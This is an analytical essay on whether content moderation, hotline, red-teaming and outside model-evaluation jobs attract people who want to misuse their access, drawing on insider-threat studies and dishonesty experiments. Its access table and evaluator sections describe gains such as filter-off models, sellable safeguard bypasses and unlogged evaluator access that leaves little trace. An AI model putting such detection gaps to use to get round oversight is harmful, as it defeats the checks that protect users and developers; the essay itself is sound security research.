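# Do oversight and trust-and-safety jobs attract people who want to misuse them?

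## The jobs, the access they give, and what would count as evidence

Trust and safety is the part of an online company that writes and enforces rules on harmful content and conduct. Its workers, like people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, need access that companies deny to everyone else. They read private messages, look at images that are illegal to possess, close strangers' accounts and sometimes use AI models with the safeguards removed. Anyone with authorised access is an insider, whether an employee, a contractor, a vendor's worker or a volunteer. Misuse means using that access for a purpose the role does not allow, such as voyeurism, stalking, theft, sale or sabotage.

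Some insiders do misuse their access. It is much harder to tell whether these jobs attract people who want to misuse it, because any large workforce will contain a few wrongdoers even if none of them took the job for the access.

### Who does the work, and for whom

Content moderators review users' material and decide whether it breaks the rules. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2020), Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed nineteen staff at a chat platform they call FanBase. Its trust and safety team had about forty people, and an established moderator handled 500 reports a week. Moderators checked reports in an "admin mode" that showed a message's context and metadata. They could then warn the user, delete the material or ban the account. Before deleting a very large chat room, moderators asked a colleague for a second opinion.

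FanBase employed its moderators directly and paid them an average of $90,000 a year, which was unusual. Much of the industry hires through outsourcing firms. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre names Teleperformance, Appen and Telus among the biggest, and describes call-centre offices with a largely migrant workforce, close surveillance and strict non-disclosure contracts. Moderators in Colombia who moderated TikTok for Teleperformance told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that they earned $10 a day. The outsourcing firm Sama once did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from its hub in Nairobi. Moderators can come across people they know in the material they review. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator there who saw his own friends' faces a few weeks into the job.

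This workforce is shrinking fast. Meta, which had paid moderators from firms such as Accenture, announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI did half of Meta's content review, and *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the company's plan to go further. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the same shift at TikTok.

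Content raters grade or label material, including AI outputs, so a company can train or test a model. Many are not employees. TELUS Digital (2026), for example, describes a "community" of translators, raters, testers and interpreters whom it engages as suppliers.

A red teamer tries to make an AI system produce harmful output or behave badly, so that its developer can fix the fault. The practice comes from the military and computer security. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues divide the AI version into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse what they find. Some red teamers are company staff, some work for outside firms, and others are members of the public who attend organised events. Singh and colleagues observed three of these events.

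Outside model evaluators measure what a model can do, often before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), AI companies reported using non-profit groups such as METR, commercial firms such as Irregular, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. OpenAI and Meta reported giving outside testers a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind reported switching off the filters relevant to each tester's field. Anthropic has given government researchers non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

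Hotline analysts handle reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. They mostly work for charities. The American clearing house for these reports is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline received 62.9 million files in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. NCMEC's *Analyst 1, CyberTipline* (2025), a job advert offering $58,000, states that reports may contain graphic CSAM and that the job involves daily contact with victims and survivors. In Internet Matters' *The job of analysing child sexual abuse images*, an analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, said he assessed more than 80 reported websites a day.

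Volunteer administrators, who are not employees, run individual groups, servers or chat rooms. FanBase had millions of rooms and left much of the everyday policing to their members, who set their own standards.

### What a misuser would gain

Without controls such as blocked screenshots or logged searches, the access comes to roughly this.

| Role | Can see | Can do | Could take away | What a misuser would gain |
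|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderator | Reported messages and images, with account details around them | Warn users, delete material, ban accounts | Copies of images; names and contact details | Illegal or intimate images, personal data on a target, power over accounts that others would pay for |
| Content rater | Whatever the task contains, including AI outputs | Grade and label | Copies of the items | Personal or harmful material if the task includes it; a chance to skew what a model learns |
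| Red teamer | Harmful outputs that ordinary users should never get | Probe a model repeatedly, with permission | Dangerous instructions; working ways round the safeguards | Harmful know-how, or a bypass to use or sell |
| Outside model evaluator | An unreleased model, sometimes with details of its defences | Query it with filters off; under the deepest access, retrain it | Outputs, trade secrets, weaknesses in the filters | An unguarded model for as long as the access lasts |
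| Hotline analyst | CSAM, victims' details, case files | Label files, research leads, speak to victims, alert police | Copies of images; children's identities | Illegal images and a trusted line to abused children |
| Volunteer administrator | A group's messages and membership | Remove posts and people, set local rules | Screenshots, contacts | Standing among members, who may include children |

These jobs give such different kinds of access that the people who want to misuse them can hardly be one group. A voyeur has little use for an unreleased model with its filters off, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack gains nothing from working on a hotline. Any attraction could therefore be strong for one job and absent for another.

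So far, the concern about model evaluators rests mostly on what their access would let them do. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case and think companies can probably manage the security risks with safeguards from other industries, such as least privilege, which limits each person's access to what their current task requires.

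### Four ways a wrongdoer comes to hold the job

The clearest case is someone who takes the job in order to misuse its access. Others arrive with the inclination but no plan. For example, someone with a sexual interest in children might take a moderation job for the wages and give in to that interest only when the images appear. Some people start with neither a plan nor the inclination, but change later because of a grievance, a debt, a break-up or a new political conviction. Others misuse their access only after an outsider bribes, threatens or recruits them.

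Self-selection, the sorting that happens because people decide for themselves whether to apply, can explain only the deliberate entrants and the people who were already inclined to misuse the job. The rest were ordinary applicants, and nothing about the job drew them in for bad reasons.

In practice, it can be hard to tell people who took a job in order to misuse it from people who turned to misuse later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign power among the reasons an AI company's insider might go rogue. A foreign intelligence service might send an agent to apply for a job or approach an engineer already in his third year there. Only the agent joined with the intent to steal, but the theft may look identical afterwards. Low pay can also lead to misuse. A $300 bribe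 is thirty days' wages to a moderator who earns $10 a day, so a badly paid workforce could produce a good deal of misuse even if the job had attracted nobody who wanted to misuse it.

### Base rate and selection ratio

A base rate is the share of a group that has a trait before any testing. Here the trait is being a would-be misuser, someone who already plans or is inclined to misuse the job when applying for it. The selection ratio is the share of would-be misusers among applicants divided by their share in the population the applicants come from. A ratio above 1 means the job attracts would-be misusers, and a ratio below 1 means it puts them off.

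Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in every 1,000 people in the local labour pool wants to misuse a moderator's access. If 3 in every 1,000 applicants want to, the selection ratio is 3, which is strong attraction, yet the other 997 don't. Now suppose the job repels such people, with a ratio of one half. A company that hires 10,000 moderators from these applicants, and whose screening (the checks made before it grants access) catches nobody, will still employ about five people who want to misuse their access, enough to produce a series of news stories.

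The ratio should compare people in the job with people who could plausibly have taken it. If a trait is more common among young men, and a job recruits mostly young men for reasons unrelated to access, the ratio measured against all adults will exceed 1 even if nobody applied in order to misuse that access. The right comparison group also varies by job, so it is different for a migrant at an outsourcing firm in Berlin than for a FanBase analyst on an American salary.

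### Why a list of scandals cannot show attraction

The number of staff caught misusing their access in a year is roughly the number of staff, times the share who misuse their access, times the share of misusers who are caught. A list of scandals gives only the product of these three numbers. The share who misuse their access also includes people who had no intention of doing so when they took the job.

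Comparing jobs requires the number of people in each job as well as the number of cases. Suppose the press reports misuse by twelve moderators and one model evaluator in the same year, out of 60,000 moderators and 500 evaluators (invented numbers again). Moderators have more cases, but the evaluators' reported rate is ten times higher, at 20 per 10,000 compared with 2. Even this comparison is weak, because with a single case among 500 people, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to about 110 per 10,000.

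Staff numbers are hard to establish and are currently changing. Some of Meta's remaining moderation teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, according to staff accounts reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Dividing cases from 2024 by the headcount of late 2026 would therefore show a false rise in the rate of misconduct.

The chance of detection varies at least as much. Outsourced moderators work under intensive surveillance. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it does not log or retain outside evaluators' prompts to its unreleased models, or the models' responses. It does this to protect the evaluators' intellectual property, though evaluators share some of this data by agreement. OpenAI will retain no data if a tester asks, where technically feasible. There are decent reasons for both policies, but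 they mean an evaluator's misuse could leave little trace with the developer. A clean public record for evaluators is therefore much weaker evidence of good conduct than a clean record for moderators would be.

### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would be data on applicants, including those the employer turned down. Suppose a company ran the same checks on everyone who applied to review CSAM and everyone who applied to review spam, at the same pay and in the same city. A higher rate of relevant convictions among the CSAM applicants would suggest that the job attracts people who want to misuse it. This comparison would miss anyone without a record, which is a serious gap, but it would measure who applies rather than who gets hired.

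The next best evidence is of offenders' motives when they took the job, such as a history of similar conduct or a search for the job's tools before applying. Misuse in the first week suggests a plan, or at least an inclination, whereas a first offense in the fourth year suggests that something changed. Timing doesn't prove motive, since a patient spy might wait, and offenders' own accounts of their motives are open to doubt.

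A third approach compares misconduct rates between roles with equal access and equal auditing, such as moderators and engineers who can open the same user records and whose activity is logged the same way. If moderators had a higher rate, greater opportunity or closer monitoring would be unlikely to explain it, but the work could still have changed them after they joined. Finding no difference would also be ambiguous, because access might attract misusers to both jobs equally.

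The practical obstacle is sample size. If auditors find misuse by 1 in 1,000 engineers in a given period and the true rate for moderators is double that, a study would need about 23,500 people in each role, compared with the forty at FanBase, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Eagerness for sensitive work is poor evidence that someone wants to misuse it. FanBase let moderators opt into or out of types of content, and one analyst told Roberts and colleagues that he was "gravitating" to high-harm work such as CSAM. He was explaining why he wanted better help with trauma. A supervisor who is Jewish had joined largely because white supremacists had used the platform to plan a violent event. People who want to stop the harm also seek out this work, and they would be most of the people an employer wrongly suspected if it treated every volunteer for the CSAM queue as a suspect.

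Employers hold most of the figures needed for this evidence. Delaney and colleagues ask AI companies to report how many employees and contractors can use models with reduced safeguards, and how many people their insider-risk teams flagged during the reporting period. They want companies to give this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences would help a malicious insider evade them. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice.

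## How pay, access and the risk of being caught change who applies

An honest person considering a moderation job compares the wage, minus the distress of viewing the material, with their best alternative job. Someone who wants to misuse the job makes the same comparison, but adds the value of the access and subtracts the expected penalty for getting caught. A simple model built from these terms shows how the same job could attract would-be misusers in one place and deter them in another.

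Put everything in dollars a month. Let *w* be the wage and *u* the value of the next best job. Let *d* be the distress an honest person expects, measured as the extra pay that would make up for it. The honest person applies if

*w* − *d* > *u*

For the would-be misuser, let *v* be the value of the access, *p* the chance that the employer catches them in a given month, and *F* the penalty, which includes losing the job and possibly prison. Their own distress, *m*, may be lower than *d*. They apply if

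*w* − *m* + *v* − *pF* > *u*

If both people have the same alternative, the wage and the next best job cancel out. The job is then worth more to the would-be misuser by

(*d* − *m*) + *v* − *pF*

When this sum is positive, would-be misusers apply at a higher rate than honest people and the selection ratio is above 1. When it is negative, the ratio is below 1. (This assumes that the two groups have a similar spread of alternatives, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

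Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job pays $2,000 a month and the next best job is worth $1,800. An honest person would give up $400 a month to avoid the distress of the work, so the job is worth $1,600 to them and they don't apply. A would-be misuser would give up only $100 to avoid the distress and values the access at $300, but faces a 10% chance each month of a $5,000 penalty. The job is worth $1,700 to them, so they don't apply either. If the chance of being caught falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the job is worth $1,950 to the misuser, who then applies.

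Would-be misusers and honest applicants are offered the same wage, so a pay rise makes the job more attractive to both and changes the selection ratio only if one group responds more than the other. Extra pay should mostly bring in honest people if would-be misusers come mainly for the access, but it could do the reverse if they care about money more than most people do.

The access a job provides is valuable to a would-be misuser only to the extent that they can't get the same thing elsewhere. Someone who wants harmful instructions from an AI model has little reason to pose as a red teamer if a downloadable model with its safeguards removed will provide them. The decision to apply also depends on the applicant's own estimate of *p*, the chance of being caught. An excellent audit system that outsiders don't know about will catch misusers but won't discourage them from applying.

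Honest people may also value the work itself, like the FanBase supervisor who joined because there were white supremacists on the platform. A sense of purpose offsets distress, and it must be why most volunteers run chat groups without pay.

### A worked example

In this example, 10,000 people might apply for a job, and 20 of them (0.2%) want to misuse it. These figures and the ones below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates for any real job.

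| Assumed application rates | Honest applicants | Would-be misusers who apply | Misusers' share of applicants | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people 5%, misusers 20% | 499 | 4 | 0.8% | 4.0 |
| Reversed: honest people 20%, misusers 5% | 1,996 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| Distress halves the honest rate: 2.5% and 20% | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 7.9 |
| Fear of auditing halves the misusers' rate: 5% and 10% | 499 | 2 | 0.4% | 2.0 |

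Would-be misusers are so rare that the selection ratio is very nearly their application rate divided by everyone else's, and the base rate hardly affects it.

In the distress case, the ratio doubles because half the honest applicants go elsewhere. The job is no more tempting to misusers, and no more of them apply. How much this matters depends on hiring. An employer who picks 100 applicants at random will hire 1.6 would-be misusers on average instead of 0.8, while an employer so short of staff that it hires everyone will get four either way.

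### Distress as a filter

Moderation can do serious psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. People who seek out the worst material aren't immune, either. The FanBase analyst, for example, wished for better help with trauma.

It is hard to estimate the model's *d* from findings like these. Surveys and lawsuits cover people who took the job, but *d* is the distress that possible applicants expect, including those who saw the advert and didn't apply. Applicants can act only on what they know. NCMEC warns of graphic CSAM in its job advert, so the prospect of distress can deter people before they apply. Someone who answers an outsourcing firm's advert may know far less, especially if former staff have signed strict non-disclosure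 contracts.

In that case distress affects who stays. If half the honest moderators quit within a year and none of the would-be misusers do, the misusers' share of the remaining staff roughly doubles, even if the selection ratio among applicants was 1. To an investigator who looked only at current staff, the job would appear to attract misusers.

All of this holds only if would-be misusers find the work less distressing than honest people do, which depends on what they want. A person with a sexual interest in children may see access to CSAM as a reward. But someone who plans to sell account details will find a beheading video about as horrible as anyone else would, so distress deters both thieves and honest applicants and leaves the ratio between them roughly unchanged. Even the person seeking CSAM might have to view a lot of other gruesome material, unless the employer lets staff choose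 what they review. Letting them choose, as FanBase did, is humane, but it also means that staff can self-select a second time, by choosing which queue to work on.

An applicant's tolerance for disturbing material is not grounds for suspicion. Former nurses and police officers may also find it easier to bear, and they surely far outnumber would-be misusers. Better working conditions, such as counselling, shorter shifts and blurred images, could lower the selection ratio by keeping honest people in the applicant pool, though they would not identify any misusers.

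### Experiments on dishonesty and choice of job

The best direct evidence on whether dishonest people favour particular jobs comes from experiments by economists and political scientists who study government work. None of the participants were applying to be moderators or red teamers.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, started from a model much like the one above. In it, people choose government work if its wage, plus what they gain from public service and corruption, exceeds the private wage. They recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and wrote down the results, earning more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that any particular student had lied, but honest rolling gives a predictable spread of totals. About 34% of the students reported totals that only the luckiest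 1% of honest rollers would reach.

Students who reported higher dice scores were more likely to want a government job. The probability rose by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation in the score, and was 6.3 percentage points higher for students above the median than for those below it. Students who kept more money for themselves when offered the chance to give to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

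To test whether the dice game predicted real corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Hanna and Iqbal Dhaliwal had checked these nurses' attendance at random over two years for an earlier project. Nurses with above-median scores were around 7 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. The nurses' scores did not predict whether doctors at the same clinics turned up, which makes it less likely that the scores simply reflected how badly the clinics were run.

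*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in Denmark, among 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. They won extra money if it matched the roll. An honest student would get about 6.7 matches on average. The study estimated how often each student cheated as 6/5 × (matches/40 − 1/6), so 20 reported matches gives an estimated cheat rate of 40%.

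Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. By the end of 2017, 155 of the participants had started work. Those who had gone into public administration had cheated less than the others by about the same margin, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

Both studies relied mainly on what students said they wanted. In *Trust the Police?*, Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2016) studied actual applicants by inviting everyone who applied to two German state police forces to take part, before any interview or test. They compared 459 applicants with 959 pupils finishing the same type of secondary school. In their trust game, one player could send money to another. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the second player either kept everything or returned enough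 to split the gains equally.

When the first player sent €50, the second player could return either €100 or nothing. About 18% of the police applicants returned nothing, compared with 25% of the pupils (the average returns were €81.70 and €74.56). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, attitudes to risk and family background. Police applicants also spent about 12% more of their own money on rewarding and punishing other players, which the researchers took as a willingness to enforce norms of cooperation.

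### How large the sorting is

These results give figures roughly comparable to the application rates in the worked example. In Denmark, 53% of the students who virtually never cheated preferred a public service career, compared with around 35% of those who cheated at least half the time, so the heavy cheaters preferred it at about two-thirds the rate of the honest students. In Germany, people who kept everything in the trust game were about 70% as common among police applicants as among the pupils.

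The Indian effect goes the other way but isn't dramatic. A gap of 6.3 percentage points would be a fourfold difference only if about 2% of the more honest students wanted government work. The share was surely much higher, because Hanna and Wang deliberately recruited from courses whose students could realistically go into either the public or the private sector.

The selection ratio of 4 in the worked example is thus well above what these experiments suggest for ordinary dishonesty. It could still be right for a rarer, more specific inclination, such as a wish to view CSAM, but showing that would require evidence from elsewhere.

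### Why the direction differs between countries

One explanation is that corruption sustains itself. Dishonest people want to be officials where bribes are common (high *v*) and seldom punished (low *p*), but go elsewhere where corruption is rare because they expect to get caught. India, Denmark and Ukraine fit this account well. Gans-Morse (2021), in *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, ran a 40-round dice game and a bribery game with students at an elite Ukrainian law academy. In the bribery game, students played citizens who could offer a bribe for a permit or bureaucrats who could accept one. Those who hoped to become judges, prosecutors, investigators and other state lawyers cheated and bribed more than their classmates, and gave less to charity. Students who wanted to be private lawyers showed no such pattern.

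Results from Russia don't fit this pattern. *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) used similar games with 804 students at a leading Moscow university and 376 at a regional one. Russia is rated as more corrupt than India on corruption indices, yet the Moscow students who wanted public jobs cheated less, bribed less and gave more to charity than those who wanted private ones. At the regional university, the students who wanted public jobs bribed less but cheated more, so the result can depend on which game is used.

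Pay explains part of the pattern, because the Danish students who cheated more also cared more about money, and the private sector paid better. Graduates in these fields start on about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) a month less in the public sector. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between the sectors at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, those who still chose public service cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private job. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more.

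Cutting moderators' pay could drive away honest applicants who have better options. Danish civil servants earn less than bankers, but they have professional careers that many honest graduates want for other reasons. An outsourced moderator on $10 a day gets few of those other benefits, so the Danish example does not justify paying moderators badly.

Official pay can also understate what a job is worth. Ukraine's public sector pays less than its private sector too, but Gans-Morse cites evidence that state employees spent and owned about as much as private-sector workers. This suggests that they had unofficial income, so that, in the model's terms, a high *v* made up for a low *w*.

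Gans-Morse and colleagues suggest that students in Russia who wanted to get rich had better prospects in the private sector, some of them possibly illicit. That is a difference in *u*, which the simple model assumed was the same for everyone. They also suggest that Russian officials may become corrupt after joining, that the universities in the study may be unusually honest places, and that the state's social and geopolitical aims may attract idealists. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

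What people expect from a particular job probably matters more than how corrupt the country is overall. In 2016, 38% of Ukrainians and 34% of Russians reported paying a bribe for basic government services, a gap too small to reverse the sorting. But the Ukrainian study concerned courts and law enforcement, and in a 2015 poll 66% of Ukrainians called the courts "very corrupt", compared with 20% for public utilities. In Moscow, students aiming for the federal civil service were more like those seeking private jobs than other would-be public employees were.

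High dishonesty among people who want a job also doesn't show that the job attracts dishonest people. In *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues gave a five-round dice game to 1,091 male students in ten countries, all of whom wanted public-sector work. The average cheat rate was 43% in the five least corrupt countries and 73% in the five most corrupt. The analysis left out students who wanted private-sector jobs, so the difference could be entirely due to how common cheating is among students in each country. The selection ratio would then be 1 in every country, meaning that students who wanted public-sector work cheated at the same rate as students overall.

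### From dice games to moderation and red teaming

Dice games measure willingness to take small amounts of money dishonestly when nobody can prove it. Besides the Indian nurses, Olsen and colleagues list studies in which cheating at such games predicted misbehaviour by Swiss schoolchildren and rule-breaking by prison inmates. It is reasonable to expect cheating to have some connection with selling user data, taking bribes to restore banned accounts or claiming pay for ratings never done.

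Cheating at dice is much less closely connected with other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to read an ex-partner's messages, look at abuse images or sabotage an AI company out of political conviction may still report dice rolls honestly. A study that found moderators to be unusually honest at dice would provide very little evidence about voyeurism.

A bigger problem is that would-be misusers are probably rare. The average Danish student cheated at dice 42% of the time, and researchers can detect a shift in behavior that common with a few hundred people. If would-be misusers make up 0.2% of the population, a sample the size of the German applicant group would contain about one of them if the job held no special attraction for them, and about four with a selection ratio of 4. Neither number would noticeably change the group's average. Friebel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule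 out extreme types among their applicants. They cite theoretical work in which public service attracts both unusually well-motivated people and a few dangerous ones, which could explain why scandals over police violence or child abuse by aid workers keep recurring. Only about 12% of the invited police applicants completed the study, and a person with something to hide has good reason to ignore a university's questions about attitudes and decisions.

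Applicants also know less about some jobs than others. Students in Bangalore and Copenhagen had a fair idea of what civil servants do and how much they can get away with. Many people who apply to an outsourcing firm probably know little about which user records they will be able to open, and they can't be drawn by access they don't know about. So for general moderation work of this kind, the selection ratio is likely to be fairly close to 1, at least for would-be misusers who haven't learned what the tools can do from an insider, such as a friend who works there.

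Red teamers and outside model evaluators are at the opposite end. They tend to know before applying that the job will give them access to the model, so the prospect of misusing that access can have more influence on who applies. They also often have well-paid alternatives, which raises *u*, and few people have the skills the work demands. Monitoring varies. The dice game, in which the chance of detection is practically zero, is a poor model of a closely watched moderation office but a closer one of Google DeepMind's unlogged access for outside evaluators. With unlogged access, an evaluator's good behaviour depends largely on the kind of honesty the dice game measures, at least when the temptation is money.

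Of all these jobs, reviewing CSAM comes closest to meeting the conditions for a high ratio. The adverts can be explicit about the material, which distresses many honest people enough to put them off but is what the would-be misusers the job might attract want to see. The penalties, which can include prison, and the prospect of a background check work against a high ratio. The model can't show which effect is larger, because nobody has measured how often people with a sexual interest in children apply for this work compared with everyone else.

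## How many offenders took the job in order to offend

Employers rarely publish data on applicants, so researchers have mostly studied people who got caught and tried to work out when they decided to offend. No study of this kind appears to cover moderators, content raters or red teamers. The figures come from studies of spies, thieves and saboteurs in government and business, and of people who abused children through their work.

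### Spies, thieves and saboteurs

CPNI (2021), the British government's advisory body on protective security, separates deliberate entrants from existing staff who act on their own initiative or whom outsiders recruit or coerce. (CPNI has since become the National Protective Security Authority, or NPSA.)

The agency's 2013 Insider Data Collection Study covered about 120 cases. According to NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015), most of the insider acts came from employees who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. The risk factors NPSA lists are consistent with this, since personal problems can arise at any point in a career, and poor management and ineffective grievance procedures affect only existing employees.

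CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013) includes the case of Jessica Harper, who worked in the fraud department of Lloyds Bank and stole £2.4 million over five years by submitting false invoices. She felt she deserved the money for working long hours. CPNI also found that many thefts and improper searches of personal data were opportunistic, although organised criminals had cultivated some of the staff involved.

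The clearest figures come from the American military. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who had taken material from the Department of Defense without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, and a third settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve.

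Nine of the 83 (11%) had sought a job intending to take material. The researchers found no evidence of this for the other 74 and concluded that the overwhelming majority of offenders became malicious after joining.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Public sources didn't reveal the marital status of 42 of the 83 people, or the education of 39, so they are unlikely to show reliably what someone intended when he applied. The group of 74 includes anyone whose early intentions left no trace. The count of deliberate entrants may also include people who joined honestly. Jaros and colleagues give turning down promotions to keep access to classified information as an example of seeking out a job in order to take material, but a person could do that years after joining. The true share of deliberate entrants could therefore be higher or lower than 11%, though higher seems more likely.

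Some evidence suggests that people turned after they were hired. Twenty had a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance, that contributed to their decision to offend. Relationship trouble contributed in eight cases, and a personal loss, such as a bankruptcy or a death, in four. Thirteen people wanted revenge, which usually takes some time in an organisation to develop. But the most common motive was money, with 40 people, and Jaros and colleagues found few signs of financial pressure among the offenders and attributed this motive to greed rather than debt. Someone may well have been greedy before taking the job, even if he had no plan to steal when he applied.

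Colleagues can also push someone towards misuse without meaning to. In CREST's *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, a recorded debate between two researchers, the organisational psychologist Rosalind Searle described an employee at a scientific workplace who didn't fit in socially and whom colleagues jokingly called "007". The nickname gave the employee a place in the group, but it also encouraged them to act like a spy, and over time they became a serious insider threat.

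*Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reports on the largest collection of cases with published figures. It covers about 1,100 people who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or other misuse, mostly in cases from American federal criminal courts. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%), and 238 (21.3%) had colluded with at least one outsider. Another 683 had no known accomplice. Only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, and two-thirds of those committed IT sabotage, so disgruntlement is a poor explanation for the typical fraud.

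The institute gives no figure for people who took the job in order to offend. The recruitment figure can't be used instead, because an outsider might bribe a long-serving employee or persuade a friend to apply. Anyone planted by a gang or a competitor is colluding with an outsider, so planted insiders are unlikely to make up much more than a fifth of these cases, unless many of them are among the 123 for which the institute couldn't tell whether there was an accomplice. This estimate excludes people who joined to steal on their own.

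More court cases won't necessarily show how many offenders took the job in order to offend. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant stole the files, but seldom has to prove that he already intended to when he took the job. OffSeq's *Inside the Data on Insider Threats* reports that the security analyst Michael Robinson spent 14 months studying more than 1,000 legal cases, and the same difficulty applies to those.

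*Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (Whitty, 2021) examines 99 British cases, drawing on interviews with investigators, managers and co-workers who knew the insider. Whitty found several pathways to an attack, and her types of insider include "the career criminal" and "the addict" as well as the disgruntled employee. Co-workers can often say when someone's behaviour changed, which court papers may not mention. Co-workers are less help with a person who hid his intentions from the first day, because they never saw him behave any other way.

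### The case for worrying more about infiltrators

The security specialist Nick Catrantzos thinks employers pay too much attention to disgruntled staff. In *Tackling the Insider Threat* (2010), he argues that a prepared infiltrator is the graver threat. An infiltrator, as he uses the term, sees himself as the organisation's adversary before he joins it, which makes him a deliberate entrant.

The argument is based on a Delphi study, in which a researcher questions experts separately over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. From January to April 2009, Catrantzos emailed three sets of questions to a dozen specialists in fields such as counter-espionage, fraud investigation and workplace violence. Each had at least 20 years' professional experience and had managed or investigated insider threats first-hand. The specialists had no contact with one another.

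In the first round, the experts named the disgruntled employee as the worst threat and recommended the usual defences, including random audits, background checks and monitoring. Catrantzos then asked them to think like attackers. The experts realised that they could get past these defences, and that for a devastating attack they would rather send in someone new than rely on an angry employee.

They accepted that a career employee knows more than an infiltrator about how to cripple the organisation, but they expected a disgruntled employee to be volatile, self-absorbed and likely to wreck the plan out of spite if nobody consulted him. An infiltrator takes direction and hides the warning signs. He doesn't need years of inside knowledge, because a lot of information about possible targets is online, and the operator of a dam or a power station can't move it once the details are out. He may also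 find it easy to get hired, because many employers are short of skilled people and welcome a qualified applicant with no convictions, and he can apply for a staff job and a contractor's job at the same time.

Catrantzos is arguing about how much damage infiltrators could do, which is consistent with the finding that they are rare. The American defence cases included nine people who sought out the job and 74 others. If each of the nine had done about eight times as much damage as each of the others, they would have caused half of the total.

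Catrantzos limited the question to attacks that could destroy an institution, and he had terrorists in mind, so it is less clear how far the argument applies to other offences. His experts were choosing an agent on behalf of an outside group, whereas a voyeur or a stalker usually acts alone. The experts' change of mind carries some weight because they started from the opposite view, but it is still the judgement of twelve people about an attack the researcher had told them to imagine.

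Intelligence services seem to rely heavily on people who are already inside. Catrantzos quotes the memoir of a KGB officer who thought that most of the work of recruiting agents was "finding people who want to be recruited". The American defence cases fit that description, since 47 of the 83 offenders approached a foreign government or other recipient with an offer, while recipients made the first approach to 24.

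The best current example on Catrantzos's side is North Korea, whose IT workers get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Several of the security staff surveyed for SpyCloud's *Insider Threat Pulse Report* ranked this scheme high among their concerns, particularly security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The American defence cases end in 2017, too early to show much of it. These workers certainly join under false pretences, but in large part they want the salary, which helps fund the North Korean government and which any well-paid remote job would provide. The scheme is therefore good evidence that organised infiltration happens on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that sensitive access is the attraction.

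### People who abuse children through their work

The closest parallel to a moderator who seeks out CSAM is probably someone who takes a job with children in order to abuse them. Researchers have asked offenders who worked with children why they chose the job, and their answers look quite different from the insider cases.

*Professional Perpetrators* (Sullivan and Beech, 2002) reviews earlier research on people who use their work to target and abuse children. It cites a 1988 study by Faller in which most offenders in institutions were deliberately seeking situations where they might abuse children. Those offenders could include people who took the job honestly and later volunteered for night shifts, so seeking such situations isn't quite the same as taking the job in order to offend.

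In 2004, Sullivan and Beech published a study of 41 men who had abused children they worked with. Twenty-three of the men were Catholic priests or religious brothers, and 14 of those also taught. Sullivan's *Challenging the myths about perpetrators of child sex abuse* reports that 15% of the men said they had chosen their profession exclusively to get access to children to abuse. For another 42.5%, abuse was part of the motivation but not the main part.

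Those percentages match 6 and 17 men out of 40, presumably because one man gave no answer. With so few men, the usual 95% intervals are wide, running from about 7% to 29% for those who took the job only for access and from about 42% to 72% for all who gave access as at least part of the reason.

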